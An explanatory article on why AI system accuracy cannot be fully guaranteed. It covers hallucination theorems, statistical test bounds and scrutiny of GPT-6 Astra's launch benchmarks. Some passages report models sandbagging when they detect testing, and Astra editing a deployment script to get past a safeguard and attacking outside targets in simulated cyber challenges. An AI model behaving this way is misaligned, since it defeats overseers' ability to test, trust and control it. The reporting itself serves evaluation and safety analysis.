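# Can companies guarantee the accuracy of AI systems, and why do developers hold some of them back?

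## What a guarantee of accuracy would mean

Companies sell AI systems that answer questions, write software and carry out tasks, and all of these systems make mistakes. A company cannot promise that a general-purpose model will always be right, but it can guarantee certain narrow properties of a system, put an upper bound on some error rates, and promise to pay for errors.

The best-known AI products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from vast amounts of it. These three companies are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose models. They release most of their models knowing that the models will sometimes be wrong. They delay or withhold a few, sometimes because of accuracy and sometimes for largely unrelated reasons.

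In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and DeepSeek as they stood in November 2025. None of the six services guaranteed accuracy, and all six disclaimed warranties to both free and paying users. The study did not cover contracts with businesses. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), people use the output at their own risk, and the company's liability is limited to twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. OpenAI's stated reason for caution is that machine learning is probabilistic. In its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), Anthropic sets a similar cap of six months' fees or $100 and warns that an answer can look accurate merely because it is detailed.

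### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". "Right", "around" and "back" are all reasonable, so each gets some probability, and the software picks among them partly at random. This is the main reason the same question can get different answers.

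This basic procedure does not check whether the finished sentence is true. In training, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts text better. A likely sentence is often true, but it can be false. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) acknowledges that the most likely next words may not be the most accurate ones and says that users should not rely on the output for facts. Many products now add a web search or a calculator, which gives the model better material to work from, but the model still writes its answer token by token.

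A developer can reduce the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token, but identical questions still often get different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports that an openly available model gave 80 different answers when sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The answers differed because computers round when they add numbers, so the order of the additions slightly changes the total, and a server changes that order depending on how many other requests it is handling. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that small change decides which one the software takes.

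The engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that the order no longer depended on the load, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate trial, the change slowed a batch of requests from 26 seconds to 42. A company can therefore ensure repeatability, but this narrow property doesn't make the answers true. A model that wrongly gave Feynman's birthplace as Boston would now give the same wrong answer all 1,000 times.

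### Wrong answers, missing answers and confidence

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

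Accuracy is the share of all questions that a system gets right. It takes no account of what happens on the rest, where the model may either state something false or abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows how much this can hide, with results for two of the company's older models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

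| Share of all questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right (accuracy) | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini comes out slightly ahead. It also gave almost three times as many false answers.

The phrase "hallucination rate" also needs care because different tests use different denominators. The first model in the table was wrong on 26% of all questions, but it attempted only 48% of them, so it was wrong on 54% of its attempts. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual knowledge, instead divides the number of wrong guesses by the number of questions to which the model does not know the answer. If every question that the model failed to get right counts as one it did not know, that rate is 33%. All three rates fairly describe the same test results, so customers learn very little from an advertised rate without its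 denominator.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A calibrated model can still be inaccurate. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but wrong on two questions in five. Calibration makes it possible to limit errors with a confidence threshold. If a calibrated model answers only when its confidence is at least 90%, then in the long run no more than one in ten of its answers will be false. But the threshold is only as reliable as the calibration, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives the standard warning that a confident response may not be correct.

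A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, as Kalai and colleagues observe. OpenAI says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions have no answer that anyone could determine, but that hallucinations are avoidable, because a model can abstain in this way. That seems right, but a useful model has to abstain on the questions it would get wrong and answer the others, and it is hard to tell them apart.

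### Proofs, statistical bounds and promises to pay

People use the word "guarantee" for at least three things, and it makes a large difference which one a company is offering.

A mathematical guarantee is a proof. For example, an engineer can prove, with a computer checking every step, that a sorting program given any list of numbers will return the same numbers in ascending order. But the proof covers only what the engineer specified. If the specification required only ascending order, a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. To prove in this way that a chatbot's answers are true, someone would first have to define precisely what makes any given English sentence about the world true, and nobody knows how to do that.

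A statistical guarantee gives an upper limit on how often something goes wrong, and on the chance that this limit is mistaken. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) offer one for developers deciding when to stop testing, in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. The developer picks a tolerance, say 1%, and a risk of being wrong, say 5%. It then runs the system on realistic tasks one at a time and records each new kind of failure. After every task, the method computes an upper bound on the chance that the next task will reveal another new kind. Once the bound drops below 1%, the developer can stop, and there is at least a 95% probability that the true chance is also below 1%.

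Ordinary bounds are not valid under this sort of peeking, because a tester who checks after every task and stops at the first good number will sometimes stop on a lucky streak. The new method stays valid however often the developer checks. It covers only unfamiliar failures, so the developer still has to fix the familiar ones or plan for them. The basic version assumes that the test tasks are independent draws from real use, but Li and colleagues extend it to tasks drawn in other known ways and to automatic graders that make mistakes.

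A contractual guarantee is a promise to pay. For example, a vendor might offer $1,000 for every invoice its model misreads. One common form is the indemnity, in which one party agrees to cover some of another's losses. OpenAI's *Service Terms* refer to indemnities the company owes its customers, but these don't cover anything it offers as a beta or preview. Such a promise changes who pays for errors without changing how often they occur. A company can therefore make it honestly about a model it knows makes mistakes, as long as it can estimate how much it will have to pay.

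### Why an average hides the expensive errors

The bill for a guarantee is the expected loss, which is the probability of an error times the cost of one error times the number of uses. Suppose an assistant handles a million requests a day. On 2% of them, it makes a small mistake that wastes 50 cents' worth of somebody's time. On one request in 100,000, it makes a serious one, such as sending a payment to the wrong account, that costs $50,000.

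- Small slips: 0.02 × $0.50 × 1,000,000 = $10,000 a day.
- Serious errors: 0.00001 × $50,000 × 1,000,000 = $500,000 a day.

If the two kinds of error never occur together, the assistant's accuracy is 97.999%. Removing every small slip would raise it to 99.999% and save $10,000 a day. Removing every serious error would raise it only to 98% but save $500,000 a day. Accuracy counts every error equally, so it barely reflects the serious errors that cause most of the loss.

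Experience is also a poor guide. A customer who sends 1,000 requests a day will see a serious error about once every 100 days. If that customer tries the product for a month before buying, they have about a 74% chance of seeing no serious errors.

### What a run of clean tests can show

A developer faces the customer's problem on a larger scale. Suppose that a model fails each test with the same unknown probability p, and that the tests are independent. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. After n clean tests, the question is how large p could be before such a clean run would have been a real surprise. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%:

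(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on a system's failure rate is about 3/n after n independent tests without a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, traces such bounds to statistical work from 1934 and 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons who reported operations without complications to use the rule when they had more than 30 patients.

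For a model that has passed 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. At a million uses a day, that allows up to 3,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower or even zero, but the tests can't establish that.

Lowering the bound to one failure in a million uses takes about 3 million tests without a failure. Even at that failure rate, a system used a million times a day would fail about once a day. For 99% confidence, *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) puts the number of tests at 4.61 million, and it suggests that much of the software inside machines is small enough to run millions of tests easily. Language models are harder to test because somebody has to judge the answers. At ten minutes per answer, 3 million answers would take one person about 250 working years. The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars,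 with miles in place of tests.

Ordinary testing is still useful, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, disputes critics who come close to calling it worthless. For a harm that would appear in 1% of answers, 299 clean tests are enough to rule out that rate at the usual 95% level, and AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, contains 520. For rarer harms, the same number of tests provides much less evidence. If a tester initially thinks a model is equally likely to misbehave once in 1,000 answers or once in 2,000, a clean run on all 520 requests lowers the probability of the worse rate only from 50% to about 44%. If the two candidate rates are one in 100,000 and half that, the probability barely changes.

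All of these figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use, and both assumptions can easily be wrong. A developer who rewords each of 100 questions ten times has 1,000 tests. But if the ten versions of a question tend to pass or fail together, the developer effectively has closer to 100 tests, and the bound is nearer 3% than 0.3%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) lists other possible explanations for a record with no failures: the inputs may all have been easy, or the method of generating them may have systematically missed the region where the software fails. The paper also finds that a few failures can sometimes help a cautious assessor, presumably because they show that the tests can reach a fault.

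The bound also depends on the grading. If the grader overlooks half of all failures, 1,000 tests with no recorded failures support a bound of 0.6%, twice the nominal 0.3%. Graders can also mark a correct answer wrong because the answer key lacks that particular wording, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out. Another difficulty is that models can deliberately underperform when they detect that they are being tested, as Kaur notes. A model that behaves differently in testing may pass any number of tests without revealing how it behaves in use.

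## A 2025 proof about why language models state falsehoods

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the September 2025 paper with the birthday example, Kalai and colleagues offered a two-part explanation of why language models state falsehoods. The first part is a theorem showing that the statistics of training push a model towards some false statements even if the training data contain no errors. The second part is mostly an argument about incentives. It holds that the false statements survive later training because the usual tests reward guessing.

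The two parts correspond to the two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. This produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly. In post-training, the developer adjusts the base model to follow instructions and, ideally, avoid falsehoods. ChatGPT and Claude are post-trained. Much of the disagreement over the theorem's meaning arises because it is about base models.

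### From judging statements to generating them

A language model that always abstains makes no errors, so no proof can show that every language model errs. Kalai and colleagues instead use a reduction to show that a model good at predicting text will make errors. A reduction is a proof that anyone who could solve one problem could also solve a second, which makes the first at least as hard. Here the first problem is generating valid text, and the second is judging whether a given text is valid.

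The proof starts with a finite set of plausible texts, some valid and the rest containing errors, and assumes that the training data come only from the valid ones. It then sets up a quiz in which the quiz-taker has to label each item valid or invalid. Each item has a 50% chance of being a valid text, drawn as often as it occurs in the source of the training data, and a 50% chance of being an error, picked at random from all the errors in the set.

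A language model can take this quiz because it assigns a probability to every text. It labels a text valid if the probability that the model would generate it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The model can lose marks in two ways.

- It labels an error valid. Each error turns up in the quiz with probability 1/(2|E|), but it got past the rule only because the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|. So the model generates that error more than twice as often as the quiz contains it.
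- It labels a valid text invalid. The model has then given a low probability to something that the source does contain. If its total probability for low-rated texts matches the source's, the missing probability must sit on other low-rated texts. Valid ones can absorb only a little, at most 1/|E| each, and errors take the rest.

Adding the two cases gives the theorem:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

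The error rate is the probability that a text generated by the base model contains an error. The misclassification rate is the share of quiz items the model labels wrongly. |V| is the number of valid texts, so |V|/|E| is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability of the texts above the threshold under the model and their total probability in the source.

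For example, a person's birthday may be missing from the training data. One date is true and the other 364 are false. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it labels all of them invalid. It is right about the false dates and wrong about the true one, for a misclassification rate of one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

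The bound does not rule out a model that always outputs "I don't know". If the source always gives the date, this model puts all its probability on a text the source never contains, so δ is 1 and the bound drops below zero.

Base models can't easily escape that way. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the text that actually comes next. If the model gives the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities down or up together would reduce the loss. δ is the slope of the loss in that direction, so training that reaches a minimum leaves it near zero. Kalai and colleagues also reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4, a 2023 model, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and less so afterwards.

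"Calibrated" has a narrower meaning here than when it describes a model's stated confidence. A small δ means the model produces a certain set of texts about as often as the source does. A model that abstains whenever it is unsure can have a large δ and still be right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence.

### Birthdays that appear only once

The theorem applies most strongly to arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern a model could learn. Predicting how often a base model will get these facts wrong requires an estimate of how many are missing from the training data. Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training examples.

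Suppose there are ten statements about birthdays in the training data: five about Albert Einstein's, three about Marie Curie's, and one each about two people known only from their obituaries. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%. (The denominator is statements. Half of the four people are singletons, but that is a different number.)

The mathematician Alan Turing worked out why the number of facts seen only once helps to estimate how often new facts will appear. If the ten statements are put in random order, the last one introduces somebody new only if it is one of the two singletons, which has a 20% chance. The eleventh statement from the same source should therefore be about somebody new roughly 20% of the time. A calibrated base model has to give dates for such people about as often as the source does, and 364 out of 365 of its guesses will be wrong.

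For N training examples, the bound for birthdays holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With ten statements, the third term is far larger than the others. With 100 million statements and the same 20% singleton rate, the corrections are about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a base model with δ = 0 gives a false date for at least 18% of birthday prompts, weighted by how often each occurs in the training data. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate in this example would be at most 20.1%, so the bound can't be improved much.

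The idea goes back to Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. With at least 99% probability, they showed, the hallucination rate of a model generating text without a prompt is at least

share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. Their example is a sentence about a woman named Alexa Wilkins eating a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting well. A model that composes whole sentences of this kind, with the same feel for what is likely, will mostly be making them up. The 2025 paper added prompts and the option of abstaining, neither of which the earlier bound covered.

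Facts that appear many times or follow from rules, such as sums, create no such pressure. Models seldom get the capitals of countries wrong. However, they are notorious for inventing books and articles, which this reasoning doesn't explain, since a published title usually appears in several places. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. The bound is therefore only a minimum, and some well-known failures are probably errors beyond it, perhaps including the invented court cases that cost some lawyers a $5,000 fine.

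Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts. It receives the word as tokens, something like D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one D. A better model can fix an error like that, but it can't work out a birthday that was never recorded.

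### Why the guesses survive post-training

Post-training could teach a model to say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers undermine this by choosing models based on their test scores. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing is therefore always the better strategy, even when p is as small as 1/365, as it is for a random guess at someone's birthday.

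"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including the programming test SWE-bench and the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, lower than the 5 or 6 that a fair answer with some hallucinations could receive.

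The remedy is to take L points off for each wrong answer. Answering is then worthwhile only if its expected score is above zero:

p − (1 − p) × L > 0, which means p > L/(1 + L)

To make a model answer only above a chosen confidence t, set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3 points, and 90% needs 9. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 for the 75% threshold.) At a penalty of 3, a model that is 60% sure would score an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it does better to abstain.

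Some school examinations have long deducted marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose going further by stating the penalty in the question itself, as a confidence target. Otherwise, a cautious model or a bold one could score best, depending on a penalty the question doesn't state. They also want these targets in mainstream benchmarks, because developers can too easily ignore a separate test for hallucination. One benchmark, AA-Omniscience, already penalises wrong answers.

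Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on four models from 2025 using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They compared each model's ordinary answers with a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it finds that the answers disagree. The table gives shares of all questions, with no penalty stated. The shares of wrong answers were calculated by subtraction from the published scores.

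| Model | Right, ordinary | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, ordinary | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. When the questions came with a stated penalty of one point, the safeguard raised all four scores, for example from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5. It also helped when the models were instructed always to guess, but that result isn't fully comparable because the models used their two attempts to pick the better answer.

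Stating the penalty made the models abstain more often, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models had negative scores without the safeguard, and they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

A smaller trial, again with GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, shows that abstaining can make a model look less knowledgeable than it is. When both models were told to guess every time, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, overtaking o4-mini's, which barely changed, from 20.6% to 20.2%.

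These results support the claim that scoring models on accuracy discourages a known remedy. They don't show that developers would build more truthful models if the benchmarks changed, which nobody has tested at scale. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. They also point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift, but a single penalty treats both errors alike. A test designed to catch rare, serious errors would need a different penalty for each kind of question.

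### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues hold that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". Their counterexample is a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which abstains on everything else. It never hallucinates but is of little use outside its database. Most of what people want from a model lies between this program and one that always guesses, and the theorem sets no minimum error rate there. It implies only that a model that avoids such errors must give up calibration in the sense of δ. In the four-model experiment, Gemini 3 Pro eliminated 19 percentage points of wrong answers but also lost 10 points of right ones. A later section covers methods of abstaining that keep the error rate below a chosen limit.

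Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, used the theory of computation to reach the opposite conclusion. They treat a model as a program that turns each input into an output, and the truth as a function that gives each input exactly one correct output. They count a model as hallucinating if its output is wrong for even one input, however much training it has had.

Their proof uses a diagonal argument, a technique that Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets. They list all the models of some broad kind, such as all those that run in a reasonable time, and all the possible questions. They define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's output, the correct answer to the second question as something other than the second model's output, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. To make every model wrong infinitely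 often, they define the correct answer to question n as something different from the outputs of all the first n models. Model 5, for example, is then wrong on question 5 and every question after it.

The mathematics is sound, but it supports a much weaker conclusion than the title suggests. The definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the one correct output is something else, so the proof rules out perfect accuracy on every conceivable question, not a model that never states a falsehood. If abstaining were always acceptable, a model that always abstains would refute the theorem. The proof also defines the correct answers by a function built specifically to contradict the models on the list. It shows that for any given model there is some set of correct answers the model fails to match, but leaves open whether the answers people actually want are like that.

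Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, also object that infinitely many errors can still be very rare. A model that failed on every question longer than a billion characters would fail on infinitely many questions, and no user would notice. They prove that enough good training data, a suitable training method and some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as one likes. This result holds whatever the correct answers are, and a slightly stronger version of the theorem from Xu and colleagues also holds.

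That is also a result in principle. Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about how the answer to one question bears on another, so the amount of data required could be impractically large. The singleton rate gives a rough idea of the difficulty. If the training data grew until every birthday appeared repeatedly, the rate would fall to zero and the lower bound would vanish. But Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears exactly once however large the collection gets. For facts like these, adding more text of the same kind may never be enough.

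*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the computability result that models need outside help, such as document search and human review, because they cannot eliminate their own hallucinations. The advice is sensible, but the theorem is a poor reason for it, because a model combined with a fixed database is still a computer program and the same proof applies to it.

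Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked in May whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. Within Kalai and Vempala's framework, it almost always can't, unless it also stops saying anything new. Das and Srivastava say a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. The training data are assumed to be true, so a model that hallucinates must innovate. With high probability, a model that innovates also hallucinates, so they call innovation an "almost characterization" of hallucination.

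The proof of the converse assumes that, given the training data, every statement missing from them is equally likely to be true. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of missing statements. Then any missing statement is true with probability at most K/|U|, so a model that produces even one of them hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/|U|. If K/|U| is one in 1,000, that is 99.9%. A second result shows that, with the same numbers, there is at least a 95% probability that 98% or more of the model's new output is false. More data doesn't help a model that keeps innovating at the same rate, as long as true statements remain rare among those it hasn't seen.

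Nearly everything in the paper's argument depends on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can produce correct sums it has never seen. The framework also classifies any statement absent from the source as a hallucination. For a model trained on Wikipedia, that includes a correct proof of a new theorem.

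Das and Srivastava tested the link on very simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, which predict each word from the few before it. The share of the models' texts that were new closely tracked the share that judges rejected. But the human and machine judges decided only whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern models. They read their theorems as describing innovation without feedback. If something outside the model can check each new statement, a developer can use the results to retrain or adjust the model, and the model may be able to keep producing new statements with fewer hallucinations.

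## How often a released model is wrong: the figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model a score of 4.2% on an "Internal hallucination benchmark", where lower is better. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 12.2%. The next day, The Next Web (2026) reported these figures as a fall in the hallucination rate, without naming the test. The 4.2% figure probably doesn't mean that about one answer in 24 contains a made-up fact, though most readers would take it that way.

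### What the 4.2% measures

OpenAI put the row in its table of alignment results, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend. Neighbouring rows cover behaviour such as getting round restrictions. The only hallucination test the post describes in words is a "capability-hallucination evaluation", which checks whether a model makes misleading claims about its own capabilities, such as offering to phone a restaurant when it cannot make calls. OpenAI says Astra is three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misstate what it can do, and the figures of 12.2 and 4.2 differ by a factor of 2.9.

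OpenAI doesn't say the figures are connected to this test, but they match it closely. If they are connected, a customer can learn very little from the 4.2% about how often Astra gets a date, a drug dose or a court case wrong.

OpenAI tested factual errors separately and describes the test in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and known faults at release. The company collected ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, and removed identifying details. It then measured how often a new model's response contained any error, and how often it repeated the error the user had flagged.

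OpenAI warns that it chose these conversations because they are especially prone to hallucination, so the error rates should be much higher than in ordinary use. This is another reason to doubt that the 4.2% comes from this test, since it would be a surprisingly low rate on conversations where other models had already made errors. OpenAI gives the results only in a chart, but says in the text that Astra makes "substantially fewer" factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, particularly at the settings that give it the least time to reason.

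That comparison may make the newer model look better than it is. If two models are equally accurate overall but fail on different questions, the second will score higher on a test made up of questions the first failed. OpenAI says only that the flags came from users of "prior models", so it is unclear how much this affects the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Users can also flag only the errors they notice. A wrong dose may go unflagged because the answer containing it is fluent and confident, and errors of that kind can be among the most harmful.

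The first of the two measures also depends on answer length, because a single error makes the whole response count as wrong. If a response contains 20 factual statements and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. With ten statements, it is about 10%. A developer could therefore nearly halve this rate by halving the length of the answers, without making any statement more reliable.

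### The figures that changed on launch day

OpenAI published the launch post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon. The company wouldn't say why it withdrew the post, but said the reason was unrelated to the benchmark figures. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the post. From 2:23 to 3:11 p.m., it listed hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By 5:20 p.m., the rates were 2% and 9.4%. By the following evening, OpenAI had restored the original figures, which were still in the Dutch version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* on 10 September.

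A spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact checkpoint, scaffold and test run. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model, and a scaffold is the software that surrounds the model and gives it tools. The spokesperson said OpenAI had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available model performs.

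This is a reasonable explanation for a score of 70%, where a couple of points make little difference, but when the rate is only 4.2%, noise of a few points is about as large as the rate. The revision cut Astra's rate by more than half. It also raised the ratio between the two models' rates from 2.9 to 4.7, although the gap between them only narrowed from 8.0 points to 7.4. Both sets of figures support the claim that Astra did better than its predecessor on this test, but the evidence that its rate is 4.2%, rather than 2% or 6%, is much weaker.

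Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, complained to Forlini that the system card contained "barely any details" about the hallucination benchmark and didn't even give the number of test items. They may have been looking at the test on flagged conversations, but the complaint is fair whichever test they meant, because OpenAI gives no number for either. Without it, nobody outside the company can work out how much of the change could be chance. For an observed error rate p on n independent items, an approximate 95% interval is

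p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 200 items, a result of 4.2% is compatible with a true rate from about 1.4% to 7.0%, so a second run could easily give 2%. With 5,000 items, the interval is 3.6% to 4.8%, and a drop to 2% would mean that something about the test had changed. The two models' rates fell by similar amounts, 2.2 and 2.8 points, which also suggests a change that affected both, such as a different grader or different settings. If the test is small, though, the similarity could be a coincidence.

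Reuel and Hardy also pointed out that a company can quickly rerun a test under different conditions and benefit from a better number in its marketing. Some of the other revisions fit that suspicion. For example, OpenAI temporarily lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a hard mathematics test from 87.8% to 78%, while Astra's stayed at 97.6%. But OpenAI also raised two Anthropic models' scores on a health test, and for a while it doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test, which made Astra's improvement look smaller. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that such last-minute changes are common and that he would like companies to report what they changed about the test whenever they revise a score.

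The choice of scaffold can change a score far more than any of these revisions. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar puzzles, the benchmark's creators measured 99.9% for Astra with a particularly powerful scaffold and 63% with their standard one. OpenAI says in the launch post that each score is the highest a model reached at any effort setting, and that its research set-up may give slightly different output from ChatGPT. Customers who use a cheaper setting may therefore get a higher error rate than the one in the table.

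### A correction to the health scores

On 22 September, nearly three weeks after the release, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a family of tests in which a grader marks answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians. OpenAI blamed a misconfiguration. Astra's score on HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians, rose from 63.4 points out of 100 in the launch post to 64.7 in the corrected card. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5, so Astra's lead grew from 2.9 points to 4.2. The error was small, but it had understated that lead by almost a third.

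These scores also depend on a rule about length. Long answers have more chances to meet the grader's criteria, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 on HealthBench Professional and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters and scored 68.2 before the adjustment:

68.2 − (3,185 − 2,000)/500 × 1.47 = 64.7

The rule can change which of two models ranks higher. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September, scored 59.5 before the adjustment, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 64.1. But its answers were less than half as long, and after the adjustment it led by 60.8 to 60.5. Clinicians could reasonably disagree about which model is better, depending on whether they want complete or brief answers.

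### When a test finds no failures

OpenAI added a more general caution to the card on 9 September: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It was writing about alignment tests, including several in which Astra had no failures. The point applies equally to factual accuracy. When a test finds no errors, the rule of three gives a plausible upper limit on the error rate, but only for conditions like those of the test.

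Other results in the same card show why the caution was needed. In one test, an automatic reviewer blocked something Astra was trying to do, and Astra never tried to get round the block. OpenAI then simulated what Astra would have done next in 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work. Its monitor flagged serious unauthorised behaviour in 34 of them, or about one in 1,600. In one flagged case, Astra changed a deployment script to get past a safeguard.

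The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges that were very hard to solve by legitimate means. When the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra's failure rate was therefore zero, 0.06%, 0.4% or 12%, depending on what the testers asked it to do and how they defined a failure. The institute adds that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, which makes it unclear how it would behave in a real network.

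### An outside test of factual knowledge

The company Artificial Analysis tests models from many developers, and its benchmark AA-Omniscience gives a more direct measure of factual error than the 4.2%. The original version, from November 2025, had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from tax to Python programming libraries. A response can be correct, wrong, partially correct or an abstention. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, reports two main figures besides accuracy:

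- Net score = percentage correct − percentage wrong. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that always abstains scores 0.
- Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all responses that were not correct. The denominator includes partial answers and abstentions.

In September, before the update to version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra at its highest effort setting, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's accuracy was also four points higher.

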